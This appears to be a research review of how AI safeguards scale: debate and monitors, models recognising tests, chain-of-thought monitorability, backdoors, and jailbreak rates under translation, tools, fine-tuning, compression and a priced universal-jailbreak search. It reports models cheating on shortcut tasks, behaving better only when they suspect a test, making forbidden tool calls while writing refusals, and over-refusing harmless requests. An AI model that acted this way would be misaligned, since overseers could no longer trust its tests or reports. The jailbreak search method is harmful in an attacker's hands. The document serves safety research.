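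Weaker AI judges benefited less from the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Panels of AI judges of any size did not significantly improve on their first answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why debate sometimes fails. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of the model acts as a critic that can agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, compared with hearing only the proposer.

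| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
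| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

The two pairs with the widest capability gaps gained at least as much as any other. This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, because a critic can improve a poor judge a lot and still leave it worse than a good one. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the last two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. Debate may therefore need some capability gap between the models to be useful. But Elasky and colleagues treat the rule as a hypothesis, because they tested only five pairs and the two widest gaps were both on logic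 puzzles.

The best method may also change with the gap. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The paper reports that this did 6.3 percent better than debate with the weakest judges and about 3 percent worse with stronger ones.

Some supervisors fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do optimally. On average, the models scored 39 points below the program where the warning signal was strongest, and the more capable models did not do detectably better. Models from the same group scored almost 100 percent once they were told what to compare. A developer might gain nothing from switching to a stronger monitor when a clearer instruction would solve the problem.

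### Tests that a model can recognise

A behavioural test puts a model in an invented situation, such as a chance to falsify a log and avoid a penalty, and records what it does. The result reliably predicts behaviour in real use only if the model can't tell the test from real use or behaves the same way in both. Larger models are better at telling them apart, according to a short review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

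Evaluators have measured this recognition in several ways. The simplest is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. OpenAI did this for its o3 model in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), and the news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, did it for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also asked models after each conversation whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites its figures. Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes its latest results.

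| Models compared | What the evaluators counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late in one stage of training | Mentions of an alignment test | 2% to 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Spontaneous mentions of a test | 11.0% to 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Tests recognised when asked afterwards | 12.5% to 45.5% |
| A GPT-5.5 checkpoint and GPT-5.6 Sol | Mentions of an alignment test | 43% to 16% |
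| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that recognition shaped a choice | 32% to 43% |

The measures differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The two rows for Claude Opus show that counting spontaneous mentions is an unreliable way to measure how often a model recognises a test. The newer model made fewer such mentions but recognised more than three times as many tests. The fall for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean either that it recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often.

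OpenAI traced the rise in o3's thinking about how tasks are graded to training that rewarded success at difficult tasks. This training came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. OpenAI suspects that such thinking is useful for almost any graded task. If so, more of the same training would produce more of it. Such thoughts were much rarer in real use. Reviewers confirmed them in about 0.01 percent of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns, though these samples came from newer models.

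Later training can also remove the visible signs. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples between the end of that stage and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet say whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped mentioning oversight.

Donnelly and colleagues investigated whether tools that read a model's internal activity could settle such cases. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning tests in its written reasoning. The sign showed which prompts the model had classified as tests. They then applied three kinds of tools that had no information about the sign, and none consistently did better than chance.

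This should have been an easy case, because the model relied mostly on obvious cues. It printed the sign on 99.7 percent of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 percent of the harmful requests in one safety test. When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that it was being evaluated, the rate on those harmful requests rose to 94.3 percent.

### What recognition does to test results

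Researchers can edit a model's reasoning or adjust its internal activity so that it stops treating a situation as a test. Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's recognition that it was being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding this recognition reduced it. If so, ordinary test results make such models look safer than they are. But Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models, and another in which editing the reasoning of open models had at most a small effect on their answers.

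The effect may also appear suddenly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two successive Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 57 to 53 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 cheated far less than earlier models on almost all of the blogger's other shortcut tasks, even without the extra line. But it cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flaw in its scoring. This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that was still usable for one model was no longer a fair measure of the next.

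*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made the models look less safe than they were in real use.

Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its behaviour. Telling it what the evaluation was for improved its behaviour if the stated purpose was correct and worsened it if the purpose was wrong. A model may behave badly in a test because it has guessed wrongly what the testers want. On this evidence, evaluators who find that a model often recognises tests can't tell from that whether their results overstate or understate the danger, so they can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed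 amount.

Experiments that vary a model's capability would need to measure how recognising a test changes each model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but gave little or no estimate of how that changed its behaviour. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

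### Written reasoning and the difficulty of the task

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can monitor this reasoning for signs of trouble. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues called such monitoring a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. It works only if the written reasoning is related to how the model reaches its answer. Emmons and colleagues argued the same year that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they cannot do without writing down the steps.

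*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested how much models depend on their written steps. Each puzzle began with four letters in four numbered boxes, followed by a list of swaps. The model wrote down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and checked whether the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement.

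The experiment covered 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table gives results for one family, Qwen3. A random guess would be right about 4 percent of the time.

| Parameters | Answer follows the changed step | Solves two swaps without writing | Solves four or more swaps without writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 23% | 5% |
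| 4 billion | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 58% | 4% |

When a puzzle needed written steps, the larger models relied more on those steps. This is partly because the smallest models could not keep track of the boxes at all, but the trend remained when Xin counted only puzzles where the model had been correct up to the changed step.

The third column shows how a task can leave the operating regime. Larger models could solve more of the two-swap puzzles without writing anything, so a monitor could rely less on what they wrote for those puzzles. This change was gradual from one model to the next, but a single model's accuracy fell sharply between easy and hard puzzles. The largest model solved 58 percent of two-swap puzzles without writing anything, but did no better than chance with four or more swaps.

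A more capable model could presumably manage four or more swaps. Xin tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show where the limit is for the leading models. A developer would have to find the limit again for each new model by checking which dangerous tasks the model can do without writing anything out first.

This may reconcile some of the conflicting results on larger models. As Xin recounts, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models depended less on their written reasoning on many tasks. MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, also found that more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. But monitoring worked better when the decisive facts shaped the intermediate steps and not just the final answer.

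Even when a model's answer depends on every written step, the steps can leave out something important, such as a hint that influenced the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes oversight as a chain from internal computation to written reasoning to the monitor, with separate limits at each link. Xin's experiment mainly concerns the first link.

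The monitor also has to be able to interpret the text. OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to notice that, during o3's training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight from outside the invented scenario. Anthropic found the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

Developers now measure monitorability in its own right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, has a chapter of more than 25 pages on it, with separate tests for adversarial conditions.

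Academic researchers cannot easily test long tasks in which a model acts on its own, where monitoring may matter most. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) left them out because even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably enough. Its findings, like Xin's, come from shorter tasks.

### Safeguards that improve with capability

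*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published trends and finds that they point in different directions. In one study, models trained with human feedback became harder for testers to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. In another, which tested the Llama 3 family with a lie detector that caught 99 percent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 percent at 1 billion parameters to 14 percent at 405 billion. This trend held only for detectors that caught at least 80 percent of lies.

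Several studies found that larger models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, survived safety training best in the largest models. Resistance to jailbreaks, however, showed no link to size within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Developers also report improvements from one release to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6. But a new model usually comes with new safety training, so these comparisons cannot show that capability caused the improvement. Mentions of being tested were also significantly more frequent in Sonnet 5's outputs than in those of earlier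 models, and this could explain some of its better scores.

Canale's own experiments separate the two causes better because they use the same training method at every size. On Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computing power needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. For removing a planted backdoor, whether the trainers knew the trigger mattered more than the size of the model. Removal took at most 256 examples when they knew it, but the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five sizes when they didn't.

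### From laboratory gaps to real ones

Even a trend that several experiments confirm may not continue. Canale proves that if the work needed to keep a model safe is a sum of parts that grow at different rates, measurements on small models will underestimate how fast the total grows later. Suppose the work is 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5, where N is the model's capability compared with the weakest one tested. Between N = 1 and N = 10, the total rises from 101 to 348, or about 3.4 times. Extending that trend to N = 10,000 gives a total of about 14,000, but the actual total is about a million, because the faster-growing part has risen from 1 percent of the work to 99 percent.

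The capability gaps in the oversight games also differ from real ones in other ways. The Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, and a model pursuing its own aims might try harder or be more selective about when it deceives. Engels and colleagues calculated the success of a chain of supervisors from single games, assuming the steps were independent, but in practice an error at one step could make errors at the next more or less likely. Chatbot Arena votes also measure which answers people like, while Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that debate depends on a narrower skill, namely how well the critic and the judge can each tell a right answer from a wrong one.

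Results from real use could show how much these differences matter, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such oversight methods in production.

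## Experiments that vary the setting in which a model is used

A model that refuses a harmful request in an English chat may fulfil the same request in Swahili, or when it can use tools. It may also stop refusing after a customer trains it further on harmless text or compresses it to save memory. In the experiments below, researchers took one model at a time and changed its setting, so new safety training can't explain the differences. A common explanation is that developers train and test refusals mainly on short English chats.

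### One message or a whole conversation

Many safety tests send a model one harmful message and check the reply, but a real attacker can try again. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two situations for 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and about 470 attacks that could be adjusted over several messages. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers worry about such attacks.

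The attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved their aim, ranged from 2 to 65 percent for single messages and from 8 to 88 percent for conversations. The table shows six of the 15 models.

| Model | Attack success, one message | Attack success, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
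| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

For eight models, the rates for single messages and for conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points. Five of the eight did worse in conversations, but Amazon's three Nova models did much better. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest rates for single messages but the sixth highest for conversations, so a buyer who saw only the single-message rate could easily misjudge the model.

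Part of the rise may come from giving the attacker more chances. If each attempt succeeds 2.7 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 24 percent of the time, which is about the rate for GPT-5.4 in conversations. The higher figure still matters because real attackers get more than one chance, but it doesn't prove that a model becomes less likely to refuse as a conversation gets longer.

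Extra chances can't explain the Nova results. The two sets of attacks probably differed in more than length, and the single-message attacks may have included kinds that worked unusually well on Nova models. Conley and Chang call their design comparative rather than causal. Their results are good evidence that a score from one setting does not carry over to the other, but they only weakly support any explanation of why. Conley and Chang also chose many prompts for their difficulty and tested the models without the filters a finished product adds, so the rates are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in practice.

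### Widely and rarely used languages

Experiments can vary the language of a request while keeping its meaning the same. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three small open models 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use as training data.

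The models refused 87.9 percent of the requests in languages that make up more than 1 percent of the archive, such as English and Japanese. They refused 78.9 percent in a middle group and 43.9 percent in languages that make up less than 0.1 percent, such as Swahili and Khmer. From the most common group of languages to the least common, refusals fell from 94.5 to 70.3 percent for Gemma-2-9B but from 85.6 to 28.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

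Aziz and colleagues tested whether models fail to recognise harmful requests in languages they know poorly. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between harmful and harmless requests in widely used languages, and used that difference to score every request for harmfulness. The models seem to rely on this signal to refuse, because removing it cut refusals in those languages to below 15 percent. In rarely used languages, the score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones quite well, but all the scores were lower, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which a model refuses.

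This suggests a simple repair: resetting the level for each language. The researchers did this with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, then strengthened the signal whenever a request scored as harmful. They judged the result by the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. In the rarely used languages, the repair raised that difference from about 34 points (43.9 minus 9.8) to 54.5. Some harmful requests still got an answer after the signal was strengthened.

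Not all newer models have this gap. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful English requests into up to 59 other languages and counted the unsafe answers. They also tested harmless requests with similar wording.

| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
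| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo and GPT-OSS both had perfect scores in English, so a developer could not have used those scores to predict which would fail in translation. GPT-OSS achieves its low rates partly by refusing nearly a third of the harmless requests. Llama was safer in translation than in English.

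The two studies also count failures differently. Aziz and colleagues include confused replies that neither refuse nor help, while Neuwinger and colleagues do not. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) warns that a lower refusal rate does not by itself show that anyone has got past a safeguard. In its own tests, which mixed English with Spanish or Chinese, GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4 percent of requests in all nine set-ups. Spanish and Chinese are among the most widely used languages, so the result does not rule out a gap in Khmer.

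Neuwinger and colleagues also tried to widen the range by training models on safety examples in 44 languages. The table compares three models before and after this training.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Score on a maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% to 2.9% | 2.7% to 19.8% | 83.0% to 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% to 2.0% | 4.5% to 5.3% | 84.0% to 68.5% |
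| Apertus-8B | 10.3% to 1.4% | 10.3% to 6.3% | 63.3% to 51.4% |

The models improved almost as much in languages left out of the training as in those included, so a developer may not need examples in every language. But all three models got noticeably worse at maths, and Olmo began refusing many harmless requests.

The gap plausibly arises because training data is scarce in some languages, but nobody has established whether the shortage responsible is of ordinary text or of safety examples. To find out, researchers would need to know how much of each a developer used per language, and developers seldom publish that.

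### Answering and acting

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by searching a database or sending a payment. Safety training mostly teaches a model what to write, and several groups have tested whether its refusals carry over to its actions.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the wording of each harmful request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight open models, and the table gives refusal rates for five of them.

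| Model | Chat | Encouraged to use tools, none listed | Tools listed, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model to behave like an agent made little difference to refusals. Refusals fell when the model had tools, and fell again when the instructions told it to use them. The total drop ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points across all eight models. Some of the drop may come from a change in how refusals were counted, since a judge model rated the replies in the first two columns, while the researchers looked for calls to the harmful tools in the last two.

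As with rarely used languages, the models still had the information that a request was harmful, and Rodríguez and colleagues could read it from the models' internal activity. But with tools present, a model refused only when that signal was considerably stronger than it needed to be in chat.

Tools can weaken refusals even when the tools are harmless. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models harmful questions about pictures, with or without tools for inspecting the picture, such as zooming in or reading text. All 11 refused less often with tools. The share of harmful questions they failed to refuse rose from 14.6 to 16.8 percent for GPT-5.4, from 20.8 to 25.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 38.7 to 51.3 percent for GLM-5V-Turbo, the largest rise. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture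 hardly changed the failure rate (from 34.0 to 34.2 percent), so the tool's output mattered little.

They suggest that the harmful request gets buried under tool results by the time the model writes its answer. They found more failures in sessions with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that refuses immediately makes no calls. In a better test, they repeated the original question and picture just before the final answer, which reduced failures by 7.6 percent on average. If that figure is relative, like most of their percentages, the repetition undid about half of the increase.

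These increases are much smaller than the drops Rodríguez and colleagues found. One difference is that a picture tool can't carry out the harmful request, so the model still has to write the harmful answer itself. The models also differed, and the closed ones in the picture study are larger and newer.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took only requests that a model had refused in chat and gave five open models versions of them together with tools for finance, healthcare, education or law. Between 10 percent (Command-R-7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) of the refused requests now led to an unsafe tool call. The tool versions were also worded differently, so the tools may not account for the whole change. Model size did not explain the differences between models, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama was at 23 percent. Command-R had the lowest rate largely because it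 seldom used tools. It made a call for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

Adding a safety reminder to the model's standing instructions reduced the gap. In Gemma-3-27B, 25 percent of refused requests led to an unsafe call with neutral instructions, and 3 percent did with the reminder. In Qwen3-14B, the share fell only from 63 to 39 percent.

Reminders also help larger models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 as agents, mostly under attempts to talk them into forbidden actions. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 31 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 80 percent. A reminder raised these figures to 73 and 95 percent, and raised those of the other four models from 21–33 percent to 38–64 percent. Even with the reminder, in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs a model refused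 in its written reply but made the forbidden call anyway, so anyone who read only the replies would have counted those runs as safe.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocks forbidden calls. The test detected no change in how many of these calls the models attempted, but the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Such a block doesn't depend on the model refusing, but it covers only the calls that someone thought to forbid.

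### Further training on harmless examples

Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own. Qi and colleagues first showed that even harmless examples can weaken refusals, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), which found the same problem in models that take audio. (Attackers can also fine-tune an open model on harmful examples deliberately.)

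Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned small open models on ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests. They either adjusted all of a model's parameters or used LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small add-on. The table gives attack success rates for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, two of which had extra safety training before the fine-tuning.

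| Version of the model | Before | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The version with 256 safety examples looked safer than the original before fine-tuning but was less safe in every column afterwards. Its initial score of 0 percent showed that it was inside its operating regime, but not how close it was to the edge.

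The most extreme figures come from harsh training. Adjusting all the parameters on 100 examples also cut the original model's score on a general knowledge exam from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, a drop that a careful customer would notice. LoRA on 100 examples did much less damage and left the original model slightly safer than before. With 5,000 examples, attacks succeeded nearly half the time, but the exam score was still 65.3 percent. That case is more worrying because the model still works well, so its owner has little reason to suspect a problem.

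Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly shapes the first few words of a reply. This may explain why so little fine-tuning is enough to undo it. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on what came before, so a reply that opens with an apology will usually continue as a refusal. If fine-tuning makes a helpful opening slightly more likely than an apology, safety training does little to stop the rest of the answer.

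Guo and colleagues' results fit this account. When they made the fine-tuned models begin every reply with a short apology, the attack success rate fell from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the version with 10,000. Inside the fine-tuned model, the tendency to refuse still built up from layer to layer, but a stronger tendency to comply overtook it. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe model into it restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing.

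The models retain the ability to refuse, so repairing them takes few examples. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0 percent, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. But these models had also scored 0 percent before they collapsed, so the repaired ones may be just as easy to break again. The experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest models may not be equally fragile.

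### Compression

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits, which reduces the memory the model needs. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 3-bit number 8, and a 2-bit number 4.

Compression usually applies to a model's parameters, and its effect on refusals is mixed. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), reducing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its refusals of harmful medical requests from 37.3 to 30.7 percent. At full precision, the five models in that study refused between 10.2 and 74.9 percent of these requests, so the choice of model mattered more than the reduction to 4 bits. *Silent Alarm* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that compression can also make a model refuse more often.

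Operators often also compress a model's KV cache, its working memory of the text so far, and this can abruptly remove many of its refusals. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured the share of a model's refusals that turned into compliance as they reduced the cache's precision. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 percent of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8 percent at 2 bits. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.7 and 58.1 percent at the same precisions. Qwen2.5-7B had already lost 90.3 percent at 4 bits, so no setting that saves much memory is safe for every model.

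Rounding can explain such a sudden loss. Suppose the values in one layer run from 0 to 100, and the signal for refusal is 12. With 3 bits, the available values are about 14 apart, so 12 becomes 14 and the signal survives. With 2 bits, they are about 33 apart, so 12 becomes 0 and the signal is lost. This happens because a few much larger values set the scale for the whole layer. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in some models, including Gemma. In others, the refusal signal partly overlaps with the large values or spreads over many layers.

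Operators usually check a compressed model by measuring how well it predicts ordinary text. That check would have detected the damage to Qwen, whose predictions became useless at 6 bits, but not the damage to Mistral-7B, which at 4 bits had lost 15.2 percent of its refusals but still predicted text almost as well as at full precision.

The best repair depends on the model. Giving each small group of values its own scale cut Gemma's loss of refusals at 2 bits from 91.8 to 2.7 percent and used about 3 percent more memory. The same change did almost nothing for Qwen at 4 bits, but keeping its first two layers at full precision cut the loss from 90.3 to 1.9 percent. Across the eight models that had lost a substantial share of their refusals, the recommended repair recovered between 52 and 98 percent of the loss. An operator who thinks to test refusals can find the right repair with about 35 minutes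 of computing.

### Reasoning switched on or off

Product developers can often turn off a model's written reasoning to save time and money. Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the attack success rate fell from 88.3 to 43.5 percent in conversations and from 34.2 to 24.0 percent for single messages.

They do not explain the difference, and one model's result isn't enough to establish whether reasoning makes models safer in general. But two products built on Grok 4.1 Fast could differ by a factor of two in how often such attacks succeed, and their users would probably not know which setting they had. Conley and Chang want developers to publish the safety effects of settings like this one alongside capability scores.

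## Tests against attackers of increasing skill and budget

Testers measure how much a safeguard's protection depends on the attacker by keeping the model and its setting the same, changing the attacker, and recording how often attacks succeed or how much money, time or computing power the first success takes. A developer or a government can then compare the result with the resources real attackers could have.

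### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards on four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were cyberattacks and chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one domain.

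The attacks combined 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the testers first tried each one on eight requests per domain. They tried those that worked on at least half on 24 more, and ran the ones that passed that round on all 72.

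| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated floor $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated floor $14,200) |

The averages are the money spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop there, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tries combinations one at a time. The expected cost is roughly

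cost = price per request × combinations tried × requests per combination.

This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about a hundred requests to confirm that they work. The estimate also allows for duplicates. If ten successful attacks are all variations on one idea, an attacker will take longer to find one of them than if the ten were unrelated, because there is only one idea to find.

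With this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 in chemistry and up to $206 in cyber, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. Without the quick check, a jailbreak would cost 5 to 11 times as much, so the attacker's method affects the cost more than the choice between these two models does.

The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as the cheapest domain in which to break Grok, at $24 on average. Under the single-attacker model, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke, perhaps because many of the successful cyber attacks were similar.

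The $14,200 floor for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a standard rule for interpreting a run of failures. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. Timm and colleagues took a rate of roughly 3 in 1,000 as the highest they could not rule out and calculated the cost of a search at that rate. Under their formula, twice as many failed attempts would have doubled the floor, so it depends on how many attempts FAR.AI made as well as how well the models resist attack. It also applies only to someone who searches the same collection of attacks in the same way.

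### The gain from expertise

On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 1.8 percent. The expert's experience of what usually works raised the success rate about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini. Against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert did no better than the random search.

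Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert attacks ranked in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). A developer could therefore use a cheap random search to find the weakest domains, although it would badly underestimate how often a skilled attacker succeeds.

Protection also varied by domain within a single model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain, but the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. The expert had found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5, which was no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

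The result for biology is less certain because software graded the replies. People checked 600 of its verdicts and found that it had missed 23.6 percent of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If the software missed a third of an attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67 percent, which is below the bar. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 cleared the bar. Still, "none found" is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the software missed 11 percent. The zeros for Claude and GPT look more reliable, because the human checkers found no jailbreaks among 200 replies from earlier models in those two families.

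Timm and colleagues list several other limits. Their prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. They tested models only in chat, without tools. They also left out all attacks that adapt to the target model because these cost much more to run, even though they can work best against the strongest safeguards.

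### Attackers who adjust

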